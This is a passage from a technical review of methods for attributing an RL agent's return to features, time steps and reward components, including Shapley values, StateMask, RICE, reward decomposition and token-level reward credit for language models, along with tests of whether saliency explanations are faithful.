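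The loss doesn't measure accuracy either. Exact Shapley values usually leave some loss, because overlapping features don't contribute fixed amounts. In the parliamentary vote, the smallest possible loss is 0.1, even though the corrected scores are perfect. The loss for returns rose nearly fivefold from the smallest of these games to the largest. Larger rewards explain part of the increase, since the square of the range of possible returns grew 2.5-fold. The rest could come from more overlap between features or from worse estimates.

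Beechey and Şimşek say that they can't check accuracy directly in games this large, but I think it's possible for an agent that always makes its preferred guess. There are only 81 possible codes, and each leads to one fixed game, so this agent can face at most 1 + 81 × 5 = 406 boards in the six-guess version. Sampling random orders over those boards would give good estimates of the true scores. An agent that sometimes guesses at random would visit more boards, but far fewer than 2.8 × 10¹¹ would matter.

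One published example shows why such a check is needed. The agent had guessed AACA, CCCC, CBCC and BCCC, and was about to guess CCCB. FastSVERL assigned most of the credit for this action to the last three of those guesses and their clues, and almost none to AACA. Beechey and Şimşek find this logical because they consider the first guess redundant by then. But the clues for the other three guesses leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB, and only the clue for AACA rules out CCBC, by showing that the third letter is C. The low score could be close to correct if the agent's later guesses reveal what that clue was, but it could also be a plausible-looking error.

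The unused rows of the board also got scores near zero. This is certainly right for the sixth row, because it is always empty when the agent chooses a guess.

### Continuous readings, pixels and users

FastSVERL hides features in only one state at a time, so it doesn't estimate how a permanently broken sensor would affect the agent's return. A simpler value network could estimate this. It would no longer take the explained state e as an input, and the agent would follow the behaviour network in every state. Beechey and Şimşek didn't test this version.

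Their experiments also use only states made of discrete values, such as letters on a board. With continuous readings, such as speed, no two recorded states match exactly, and the agent's experience covers only a small part of the possible states. They suggest training another network to model which states the agent visits.

*SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to continuous readings. It builds the critic from kernels, functions that measure how similar two states are. The average forecast over the missing readings can then be computed from recorded states with a formula, without modeling their probabilities. During training, the policy gives more weight to readings with higher Shapley values when it compares states.

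This agent achieved an average return of −140 on a pendulum-balancing task, compared with −719 for the same design without the Shapley values and −693 with equal weights for all readings. The scores therefore contained information useful for learning. But Li and colleagues use them to explain only the critic's forecast, not the return the agent earns.

Pixels are harder still, since an Atari agent's input has 28,224 pixel values. Qian and colleagues avoid the problem by explaining the 16 numbers to which a network reduces each frame, but they acknowledge that these numbers have no clear meaning. A reader can't tell from a high score for one of them whether the agent is watching a ghost, for example. The scores were much easier to interpret in their lunar-lander experiments, where the features are physical quantities. Vertical speed had the most influence on the actions of all three agents.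 Using objects or patches of the screen as features would keep the scores readable, but FastSVERL has no published results on images.

The easiest extension may be to explain patterns of actions. Instead of the return, Rachum and colleagues propose explaining measures such as how likely a car is to keep its speed when it is close to the one ahead. These measures are averages of action probabilities over a fixed set of observations. Because Shapley values are linear, the scores for such a measure are the averages of the scores for the individual actions, which FastSVERL can already estimate without a value network.

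It is unknown whether any of these scores help people. Qian and colleagues asked 50 participants to work out what a decision tree would do in four MsPacman states, but this tested the tree, not the Shapley values. Beechey and Şimşek call for user studies that would also show when the approximations become unreliable.

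## Attributing return to time steps and to separate rewards

A feature's contribution to the return is a single number, so it can hide large effects that nearly cancel. Suppose the driving agent from the first section can't see the oncoming car, so it keeps straight. Its expected return falls from 2.42 to 0.56, which means that seeing the car adds 1.86 points. Seeing it lowers the reward by 3 points on the first step, when the agent swerves out of the middle of the lane, but raises the discounted reward by 4.86 points two steps later, when the cars might otherwise have collided.

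An attribution map of one frame can also cover the wrong moment. In Pong, for example, a point is scored well after the move that decided it. Several methods therefore divide the return among time steps, or among the separate rewards that add up to it.

### Predicting the final reward from the whole episode

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, looked for the steps that contribute most to an episode's final reward. Their method needs only recorded states, actions and rewards, so it also works when the agent's network is unavailable. It fits a model in three stages:

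1. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence in order, summarises the state and action at each step.
2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs, turns each summary into one number f. It takes account of similarities between steps and between whole episodes.
3. A linear regression predicts the final reward as w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T, where T is the number of steps.

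Guo and colleagues use a step's weight w as its importance. The weights are the same for every episode, so the 40th step has importance w₄₀ in every game. To explain a particular game, they add the steps that correlate strongly with the highest-weighted ones.

In a Pong game that the agent won, EDGE highlighted the steps where it hit a ball the opponent could barely reach. In a lost game, it highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. The lost game shows a risk of this approach, since a model can predict a defeat very well from steps where it is already visible, even if the agent can no longer prevent it.

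Guo and colleagues therefore tested the ranking by intervening. They replayed a game up to the longest unbroken run of important steps, made the agent act at random during that run, and then let it finish normally. EDGE did better on this test than four other ways of ranking steps, in Pong and in two games in a physics simulator. In another experiment, they found the 30 steps that mattered most across 2,000 won games and made the agent act at random on those steps in new games. This lowered its win rate in Pong by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points for steps chosen by the other methods.

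One experiment with EDGE comes close to attributing the return to a feature. In the game You-Shall-Not-Pass, a runner has to get past a blocker. A blocker trained to exploit the runner won by falling over, which somehow made the runner fall too. In the lost games, EDGE gave the most weight to the steps with these movements. When the researchers hid the blocker from the runner at those steps, the runner's win rate rose by 35 percentage points, compared with 9 to 25 points when other methods chose the steps. So seeing the blocker at those steps was lowering the runner's return. The researchers had to guess which feature to hide, because EDGE only identified the steps.

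### Replacing actions that don't matter

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, do without a model of the final reward. They train a second network that watches the game and decides at each step whether to keep the agent's action or replace it with a random one. Training minimises

|η(π) − η(π̄)|

where η is the expected return, π̄ is the original agent and π is the agent with some of its actions replaced. Never replacing anything would make this difference zero, so the network also has to replace at least a set share of the actions. A state's importance is the probability that the network keeps the agent's action there.

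StateMask also uses reward matching, but it masks time steps instead of pixels. RL-in-RL hides pixels for only one step, whereas StateMask replaces actions throughout the episode and measures the combined effect. In Pong, its network randomized the agent's actions while the ball was flying towards the opponent and kept the agent's own actions as the ball came back.

Across ten games, the replacements changed the agents' returns by 5.2% on average and by 15% in the worst case. Cheng and colleagues then randomised the 10% of steps with the highest importance instead. The Pong agent's win rate fell by 85 percentage points, compared with 63 for steps chosen by EDGE. Randomising the steps where the critic's forecast was highest lowered the win rate by only 0.4 points. A high forecast means the game is going well, and the next move often matters least then.

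StateMask can miss important steps when their effects cancel, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a driving agent earns 10 on an average trip with three decisions. A random action instead of its well-timed swerve would lower the return by 3. A random action on a bend, which the agent takes badly, would raise it by 3. On an empty road, the action makes no difference. The last column of the table shows the simpler objective of a later method, RICE:

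| Decisions replaced | Expected return | StateMask: difference to minimise | RICE: score to maximise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Empty road | 10 | 0 | 10.01 |
| Bend and empty road | 13 | 3 | 13.02 |
| All three | 10 | 0 | 10.03 |

StateMask can replace all three decisions without changing the expected return, and it would then rate both the swerve and the bend as unimportant.

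Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, assume that in every state, a random action is on average no better than the agent's own. They prove that replacing actions then can't raise the return, so making the difference small is the same as making the masked agent's return large. The network's reward at each step becomes

R′ = R + αm

where m is 1 if it replaces the action and 0 if it doesn't, and α is a small bonus that discourages it from keeping everything (0.01 in the table). Ordinary PPO can maximise this. Training took 16.8% less time on average than with StateMask, and the explanations scored about as well when the researchers randomised the important steps.

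In the example, RICE correctly keeps the swerve. But it replaces the action on the bend and so rates the bend as unimportant, although a better decision there would gain at least 3 points. The assumption rules out such bends, but an imperfect agent probably meets some. In their 2023 paper, Cheng and colleagues had already tried maximising the masked agent's return directly, and found the explanations less faithful than StateMask's for poorly trained agents. This is a concern for RICE because it is meant to improve agents that still make mistakes.

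### Training again from the critical steps

RICE uses the important states as starting points for further training. Before each round of training, with probability p, it runs the agent for one episode, finds the most important state in that episode and resets the simulator to it. Otherwise, it starts from the usual initial state. The agent then trains with PPO and gets a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Setting p to 0.25 or 0.5 worked best.

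The table compares this with the same training started from randomly chosen states that the agent had visited:

| Task | Before | After, from important states | After, from random states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 10.30 | 17.03 | 11.72 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 16.56 | 15.09 |
| Evading a malware detector (%) | 42.2 | 57.5 | 48.6 |
| Hopper, a simulated robot | 3,559 | 3,664 | 3,649 |

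The comparison with random states separates the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of extra training. Random states produced only 21% of the improvement in the driving task, so knowing which steps mattered helped a lot there, but they produced 86% of it in Hopper. Training also had to mix important states with normal starts. When the researchers continued training from important states alone, as the StateMask paper had proposed, the driving agent's score fell to 7.62, which they attributed to overfitting.

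EDGE, StateMask and RICE show when a choice mattered, but not which feature the agent based it on. They can still save work in finding that feature. Every feature's return score is zero where all actions are equally good, as at the vehicle's first junction, so an analyst could reserve the slow computation of Shapley values for the important steps. Lu and colleagues suggest a similar combination, using EDGE to find the critical steps and their own masks to find the features.

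Low importance doesn't prove that the actions are equally good, because a random choice between a very good action and a very bad one can have the same average as the agent's own action. Also, if the agent has a memory, the decisive feature may no longer be in the frame, as when a car passes a road sign long before it reaches the turn.

### A separate forecast for each coming reward

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called Temporal Reward Decomposition. The critic outputs the expected discounted reward for each of the next N steps, plus a single total for all later steps.

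Their example is a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, an ordinary critic forecasts 3.26 for going up and 3.52 for going down. The new critic shows where these totals come from:

| Route | Now | 1 step ahead | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

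Both routes pay 4 points before discounting, so the drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner.

The entries always add up to the ordinary forecast, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The critic's training targets come from shifting the next state's list by one step. The target for the first entry is the reward the agent has just received. The target for the forecast of a reward five steps away, for example, is the next state's forecast of a reward four steps away, multiplied by γ.

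Towers and colleagues converted trained Atari agents to this design by retraining them, with no loss in performance. One version scored 399 in Breakout and 2,756 in MsPacman, compared with 387 and 2,433 for the original agents. But the explanations describe the retrained agent, which may not rely on exactly the same features as the original.

Because each future reward has its own output, Grad-CAM can draw a separate saliency map for each, whereas a map of the total forecast would mix them together. In one Breakout frame, the map for the reward one step ahead concentrated on the ball, while the map for the reward 40 steps ahead gave more weight to the bricks than to the ball. Towers and colleagues find this plausible because the number and position of the remaining bricks matter more in the long run.

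These maps explain a forecast, not the return the agent earned, and the difference is especially clear for the nearest reward. The agent scores when the ball hits a brick, and the paddle can't affect a ball that is about to hit one. The ball therefore dominates the forecast of the next reward, even though hiding it from the agent at that moment would leave that reward unchanged.

To split the earned return in the same way, one hides a feature, lets the agent continue, and records how the reward changes at each later step, as in the oncoming car example. Because Shapley values are linear, a feature's scores for the separate discounted rewards add up to its score for the return.

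The new critic can also compare two actions. In one Seaquest frame, it predicted a reward slightly sooner for firing at once than for waiting, and its forecasts for the two actions were nearly the same after that. Such a choice affects when a reward arrives but has little effect on its size.

### Splitting the reward by kind

Many reward functions add up several aims. The invented rewards for the driving agent could consist of 2 points per step for progress, −3 for leaving the middle of the lane and −12 for a collision. The forecasts for its two actions then split as follows:

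| Kind of reward | Swerve | Keep straight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 5.42 | 5.42 | 0 |
| Leaving the middle of the lane | −3.00 | 0 | −3.00 |
| Collision | 0 | −4.86 | 4.86 |
| Total | 2.42 | 0.56 | 1.86 |

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) trains an agent with a separate Q-function for each kind of reward. The agent adds up the Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. To explain a choice between two actions, the paper subtracts one action's Q-value from the other's for each kind of reward, as in the last column.

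When there are many kinds of reward, they shorten the list to the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here, the collision term alone is enough, because its advantage of 4.86 is more than the total disadvantage of 3.

All the parts have to describe the same future behaviour. After each step, the method finds the action a⁺ with the highest total value in the next state s′, and moves every part Q_c(s,a) towards

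r_c + γQ_c(s′,a⁺)

where r_c is the reward of kind c. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that this converges to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table.

An earlier method, HRA, instead updates each part with the action that is best for that part alone. In a small grid with gold and treasure, the HRA agent stopped directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. The cause could be seen in the separate Q-values but not in a single total. The part for gold included gold that the agent could have fetched later but never did, and taking the treasure would have ended the episode.

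They also split the reward of a lunar-lander agent into eight parts. Four were the penalty for crashing, the bonus for landing safely and the penalties for fuel used by the main and side engines. The other four were shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, such as rewards for flying slowly or getting closer to the landing pad. Near the pad, the agent's preference for firing the main engine came almost entirely from the shaping rewards for speed and distance. The crash penalty and the landing bonus hardly affected the choice.

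Juozapaitis and colleagues treat this as a warning, since developers ultimately want a safe landing. But it may have a harmless explanation. If the lander would land safely after either action, the crash penalty and the landing bonus cancel when the two actions are compared, however much they contribute to each action's forecast. One could check this by looking at the forecast of each reward under each action, as well as the differences between actions.

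### A mask for each kind of reward

Reward decomposition shows which aim favours an action, but not which features the agent needs to pursue it. Lu and colleagues' causal state distillation adds a mask for each kind of reward. Their R-Mask method doesn't need to know the kinds in advance. It trains several masks m₁ to m_K and a reward model R̂ to minimise the error in

r ≈ R̂(m₁ ⊙ z, a) + … + R̂(m_K ⊙ z, a)

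where z is the network's representation of the frame. Besides the terms that keep the masks small and separate, another makes z insensitive to things known to be irrelevant, such as the displayed score.

In the game Gopher, a farmer earns a reward of 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. R-Mask's masks concentrated on objects such as the farmer and the gopher. When Lu and colleagues predicted the parts of the reward without masks, the saliency maps sometimes highlighted a passing bird. In MsPacman, the three masks concentrated on the ghosts, the energy pills and the dots.

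However, the rewards alone don't determine this division. A reward of 0.95 could be split into 0.8 + 0.15 or 0.5 + 0.45. The extra terms favour one division over another, and a person has to work out afterwards what each mask stands for. Lu and colleagues also found that the reward predictions were less accurate when the kinds of reward depended on each other. In MsPacman, for example, a ghost is worth points only after Pacman has eaten an energy pill.

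Their experiments also show that the time horizon can change a saliency map. For a Gopher agent that had just filled a hole, they drew one Grad-CAM map for all predicted future hole-filling rewards and another for only the predicted immediate one. The long-term map wrongly highlighted the scoreboard. The immediate map highlighted the farmer and part of the ground, which is more accurate but still imprecise.

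### Dividing a response's reward among its words

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The model is the agent, and each token it writes, which is a word or part of a word, is an action. The model usually gets a single reward when the response is complete, so a 300-token response has 300 actions but only one reward. That reward often comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. Researchers can differentiate a reward model and use it to score altered responses, so its score is much easier to attribute than the reward from a game.

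Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, use Shapley values to divide the score. After the model has written a response y to a prompt x, their method:

1. splits y into units, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences
2. replaces some of the units with blanks and asks the reward model to score what is left, which gives the characteristic function v(C) = r(x, y_C) for the units C that remain
3. computes each unit's Shapley value from these scores
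4. gives the language model that value as a reward at the point where it finished the unit.

Cao and colleagues use Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups, to reduce the number of scores needed for N units from 2ᴺ to roughly N². To compute a unit's Owen value, they vary which members of its own group are included, but include or leave out every other group as a whole.

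One of their examples is a film review that calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but ends by praising a powerful and moving story. The reward model scores how positive the review is. "Moving" gets +4.0 and "powerful" +2.2, while the four words about the disturbing scenes get −3.2 in total. The scores add up to the original reward, and training uses no discounting, so every response still earns the same total reward and the best policy doesn't change.

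Cao and colleagues compared this with giving the whole reward at the end and with spreading it evenly over all tokens. The table shows the average reward after training:

| Task | Reward at the end | Spread evenly | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

SCAR did better than spreading the reward evenly, so more frequent rewards alone don't explain its improvement, and it also matters which words get the credit. The reward models that scored these results also supplied the training reward, so a separate judge is a useful check. Other language models preferred SCAR's summaries to those from models trained with the reward at the end in 61% of comparisons, and its answers to instructions in 56%. These advantages are smaller than the reward scores suggest.

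Better training is evidence that the scores contain useful information, but it doesn't show that each score is right. The reward model was trained on complete responses, so a text full of blanks is unlike its training data. Cao and colleagues say that v(C) would ideally be the average score after the language model fills each gap with new text many times, but they use blanks because this is more practical. They also note that the method may not suit rewards that depend only on a final answer, as in mathematics. If the reward is computed from only the last line, the reasoning that led to it would get no credit.

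Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, handle mathematics with a reward model that scores each step of the reasoning. A token's influence is the change in that score when a neutral token replaces it. To avoid a separate run for every token, they estimate the change from the gradient:

influence ≈ ∇R · (e − e₀)

where e and e₀ are the lists of numbers that represent the original and the neutral token inside the reward model, and ∇R is the gradient of the score with respect to e. One forward and one backward pass cover all the tokens, although the estimate can suffer from saturation like any other gradient.

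They tested the method on a model with 7 billion parameters. Its average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 48.0% with rewards for only the final answer, 50.6% with the step scores added, and 53.8% with those scores divided among the tokens. The last gain depended on which neutral token served as the baseline. Padding, which almost never occurs inside a response, worked best. With the marker that ends a response, accuracy was 50.3%, no better than without dividing the scores.

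Wu and colleagues use only the size of each influence, so their token rewards reflect how strongly a token affected the score but not whether it helped. When they also used the sign, rewarding tokens that raised the score and penalising those that lowered it, accuracy fell to 52.6%.

Others divide the reward differently. For example, *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) uses Shapley values to share it among several candidate answers instead of among tokens.

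All of these methods attribute the reward to the model's actions, meaning the text it wrote. To attribute the reward to the model's observations, such as parts of the prompt, one has to remove a part, let the model write a new response and score that response. For the language model that searched the web whenever it saw an irrelevant tag, token scores might show that the searches added no reward, but only removing the tag would show that it had caused them.

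## Testing whether an attribution is right

An attribution is a prediction about what would happen if a feature were missing, so one can test it by changing something and observing the result. The table lists the main tests, from the weakest evidence about the return to the strongest:

| Test | What the tester changes | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomising weights | The agent's network | The map depends on what the agent learned | Whether the map marks the right features |
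| Deleting or inserting features | Recorded frames | The marked features affect the network's output | Whether they affect the reward |
| Playing behind a mask | Every frame the agent sees | The visible features are enough to earn the return | Whether the agent normally uses them |
| Changing the game | Objects in the environment | The explanation holds in new situations | How much return is at stake, unless the tester measures it |
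| Changing the agent | A detector inside the network | The agent relies on that detector | Other ways of detecting the same object |
| Predicting a loss | Whether the agent can see a feature as it plays | The score matches the return lost | Other environments and other agents |

### Randomising the network

The simplest test is to replace the agent's learned weights with random numbers and draw the saliency map again. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this "sanity check" for image classifiers in 2018. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, explain the idea using an edge detector, which can draw an attractive outline of the objects in a photograph but is useless for debugging a network because the outline depends only on the photograph. A saliency method that draws nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one may have the same fault.

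Plain gradients passed this check, but guided backpropagation failed it, despite having produced the steadiest maps in the comparison of Atari agents by Rosynski and colleagues. Yona and Greenfeld argue that the test images, rather than the method, may explain the failure. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a random network may respond mostly to the digit, and correct maps for the random and trained networks would then both highlight it.

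Yona and Greenfeld trained a network to distinguish whole digits from digits with the bottom half missing. Guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for the trained and the random network, so it passed the check. It also passed when the images contained both a digit and another shape, and the maps highlighted whichever of the two the network had learned to identify. The result therefore depends on the task, and they conclude that the check may be too easy to pass to help choose between methods.

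Huber and colleagues applied the check to DQN agents in four Atari games. They randomised one layer after another, starting with the output layer, and compared the maps for 1,000 states of each game. Besides SARFA and the blurred patches of Greydanus and colleagues, they tested three methods from image classification:

- Occlusion covers one square patch at a time.
- RISE hides many random parts of the frame at once and gives a pixel a high score if the output tends to be high when that pixel is visible.
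- LIME divides the frame into segments, hides different combinations of them and fits a simple model to the results.

Most of the maps changed a lot, but the blur maps changed little when only the output layer was random, even though this layer affects the agent's choice most directly. Huber and colleagues traced the problem to the formula, which adds up the changes in the outputs for all actions. When they counted only the change for the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the learned weights. Replacing the blur with black made almost no difference.

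Randomizing the network's weights tests only whether a map depends on the network. A similar check for an attribution of the return is to keep the network and change the reward. In the earlier example of an agent that touches a ball, the ball's credit should change from +1 to −1 when the game changes from catching balls to avoiding them. If the credit stays the same, the attribution doesn't explain the return.

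### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test removes the features from highest score to lowest and records how quickly the output falls. An insertion test starts with an empty frame and restores the features in the same order. Researchers usually summarise each result as the area under the output curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

Huber and colleagues used insertion. They started with a frame of black pixels or random noise and restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame. At each step they recorded the Q-value of the agent's original action, which mostly reflects how good the state is, and the action's advantage over the alternatives. The table shows which method had the highest average score in each game:

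| Game | State value, black fill | State value, noise fill | Action, black fill | Action, noise fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman | Occlusion | RISE | SARFA | RISE |
| Frostbite | Occlusion | RISE | SARFA | Random map |
| Space Invaders | LIME | RISE | SARFA | Random map |
| Breakout | LIME | LIME | LIME | RISE |

In two cases, a map that ranked the pixels at random beat every method. Poor settings are probably not the only reason, because Huber and colleagues had tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chosen ones that did well on this same test.

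The results depended heavily on whether the method and the test used the same fill. In MsPacman, occlusion with black squares scored 3.08 for state value when the test also used black, but only 0.54 when the test used noise, which was less than the 0.85 for random maps. Occlusion with grey squares scored 0.32 on the black test and 2.98 on the noise test.

Huber and colleagues recommend SARFA for explaining actions and occlusion or RISE for explaining state values. None of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the displayed score, whereas maps from the other methods regularly did. Both kinds of map could be right, because the score indicates how well the game is going but not which way to move. All of these methods explain the agent's own forecasts, so the ranking can't be used to tell which method best finds the features that earn points.

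The choice of fill also affects deletion tests on image classifiers. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran these tests on more than 15 attribution methods and found that the ranking changed with the fill. They prove that it can change even for a linear model, where integrated gradients and occlusion are among the best methods when the fill is zero, but plain gradients are best when it is uniform noise. Suppose a forecast is 3 × speed + distance, with a speed of 1 and a distance of 5. Setting the speed to 0 changes the forecast by 3 and setting the distance to 0 changes it by 5, so a test with zeros favours maps that rank distance first. If the test adds the same amount of noise to either reading, the speed has three times the effect of the distance, so the test favours maps that rank speed first.

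Insertion gave more stable rankings, but 80% of the score came from images unlike the classifier's training data, so the test mostly measured how the classifier handles such images. Picard and colleagues also found that the fills that removed the most information tended to produce the images least like the training data. Their own fill, an image optimised so that the classifier's last layer receives only zeros, improves this trade-off, but each classifier needs its own.

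Replacing a feature with a realistic background can fail too. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, an image generator will replace the snow with more snow. In Pong, the enemy paddle is almost always at the height of the ball, so a generator might redraw a hidden paddle where it was, and the test would remove nothing.

### When the criteria disagree

Even with a fixed fill, the best attribution depends on the criterion. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with an example of four features and a model output of 20. One can read the output as the return of an agent with four sensors, which loses 12, 3, 2 or 1 points if a single sensor fails. The table compares three attributions:

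| Scores for the four sensors | Mean squared error in predicting the single losses | Loss if only the top two sensors work | Loss if the top two sensors fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The scores 12, 3, 2, 1 exactly predict how many points the agent loses when any one sensor fails. But an agent with only the top two sensors by those scores would lose 19 of its 20 points, compared with 13 if it kept the top two by the scores 2, 4, 3, 1. The scores 2, 1, 4, 3 best identify two sensors whose joint failure would severely reduce the agent's return.

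Shanklin and colleagues argue that a list of important features is ambiguous, because it could mean that the output depends on these features or that they are enough to produce it. The right meaning depends on the purpose of the explanation. An operator preparing for a single sensor failure needs accurate estimates of the effect of losing each sensor, while a designer who can afford only two sensors needs a pair that is enough to produce the output.

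### Playing behind a mask

Researchers can test a mask by letting the agent play while it sees only the part of each frame that the mask leaves visible, then measuring its return, as Yang and colleagues did in Atari. This test uses the points the agent actually scores, but a high return can still be misleading.

An agent can earn a high return from masked observations even when the attribution is wrong, because the mask's shape can carry information, just as the position of a single visible pixel can reveal which handwritten digit an image shows. Suppose a driving agent tends to steer towards the brighter side of the picture. The mask could show a patch of empty sky on the left whenever the car should turn left. The car would stay on the road, and someone looking at the masks might conclude that the agent navigates by the sky. One can test for this by keeping the mask's outline but filling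 it with the same region of an unrelated frame. If the return stays high, the agent is getting the information from the outline.

The agent may also normally rely on something the mask hides, such as a second camera, so testers should run it with the mask inverted as well. They should compare the result with what the agent earns with the full view, no view and a random mask of the same size.

### Changing the game

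Researchers often infer from a saliency map what an agent is doing, for example that it is aiming at a gap in a wall. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen examined how often anyone tests these inferences. They searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims based on saliency maps, all about Atari agents. All 46 treated the highlighted area as the agent's focus, and 40 used it to explain what the agent was doing. Only 3 had any further experimental support.

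In two of the three cases, researchers changed the game. They suspected that a MsPacman agent had memorised its moves, so they placed an extra pellet next to its usual path. The agent went past without eating it. They also turned a formation in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear the ships. In the third case, images of Seaquest suggested that an agent had not learned to surface for air. The researchers watched more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

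Some claims can't be tested. One paper said that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, but Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could disprove this. They recommend stating which objects the saliency map highlights, what the agent has learned about them and how the agent acts as a result.

They then tested three explanations of their own with Toybox, a version of Atari games that lets researchers move objects and change the score. The game itself draws the altered frame, so the result looks more natural than a frame with a blurred patch.

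The first explanation concerned Breakout, where players can dig a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball behind them. The agent's saliency map strongly highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks to the left, the highlight on the tunnel weakened, and when they shifted them to the right, it strengthened. Moving the ball and paddle to the left along with the bricks didn't restore the highlight, and neither did mirroring the whole scene. The highlight therefore depended on where the tunnel was, so it is poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general. However, the experiment compared only saliency maps. Testing whether the agent aims would require counting how often it hits the ball into the moved tunnel.

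The second experiment measured reward. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often highlighted as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues suspected that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. They changed the displayed number in four ways:

- reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps
- kept it fixed for the whole game
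- started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

In 50 runs of each version, the agent's reward fell by varying amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27 for maps made by hiding whole objects, and −0.10 to −0.02 for maps made by blurring.

The saliency maps correctly showed that the agent depended on the score display, but not how much of its reward depended on it. Unfamiliar input could also have caused part of the loss of reward, since the score never counted down in training.

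The third explanation was that the agent watches nearby enemies in order to avoid them. The blur maps gave this some support. In 1,000 frames of normal play, closer enemies tended to be more salient, with correlations between distance and saliency ranging from −0.19 to −0.32. When Atrey and colleagues changed the enemies' positions, the correlations were between −0.13 and 0.13, with no consistent sign. Something else that varies with distance during normal play may have caused the original pattern. The experiment shows that saliency is a poor guide to an enemy's distance, but it doesn't show whether the agent avoids enemies.

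### Changing the agent

One can also damage the part of the network that seems to detect an object, instead of changing the game. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding RL Vision* with an agent that plays CoinRun. The agent has to get past buzzsaws, enemies and lava in a randomly generated level to collect a coin at the end, which is its only reward.

They attributed the critic's forecast to a hidden layer of the network and grouped that layer's outputs into features that responded to particular objects. They then edited the weights by hand to make one copy of the agent blind to buzzsaws and another blind to enemies moving left. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels each agent failed, by cause:

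| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 13.05 |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 6.09 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 32.35 |

If the coin is worth 1 point and there is no discounting, the return is the share of levels completed, so the buzzsaw edit lowered it by 0.12 and the enemy edit by 0.05. The extra failures had the expected causes, which is good evidence that Hilton and colleagues identified the detectors correctly. Enemies can change direction, which may be why the enemy edit also led to more collisions with enemies moving right.

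But the attribution had missed some of the ways the agent detects buzzsaws. Making the buzzsaws invisible but still deadly lowered the return by 0.32, more than twice as much as the edit did, so the edited agent must still have been able to detect them. Further edits never removed more than about half of the agent's ability to avoid buzzsaws unless they also damaged other skills.

Hilton and colleagues also found errors in the forecast that made no difference to the agent's behaviour. A yellow-brown shape in the background, which the network misidentified as a coin, raised the predicted chance of success from 95% to 98% for one step. In another frame, the network misidentified the agent as a buzzsaw, and the forecast fell from 94% to 85%. An attribution to these shapes would correctly explain the forecast but would be wrong about the return.

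This kind of test needs a network with recognisable detectors. When Hilton and colleagues trained agents on only 100 levels, two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of the features interpretable. With 100,000 levels, they judged 70% to 96% interpretable. Hilton and colleagues call these judgements subjective and noisy, but the trend suggests that editing may be harder for agents trained on a single fixed game, such as Pong.

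Neither the edits nor the invisible buzzsaws show whether the agent heads for the coin or just for the end of the level. Both strategies earn the same reward when the coin is always at the end, so telling them apart would require moving the coin.

### Testing explanations in words

A language model can turn attribution scores into sentences, but it can introduce mistakes. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) presents CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, a benchmark for testing such explanations. Its three agents play Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with different rewards. One looks for diamonds, one hoards items, and one is a pacifist that loses reward for attacking monsters. Knowing how people usually play is therefore not enough to explain what a particular agent does.

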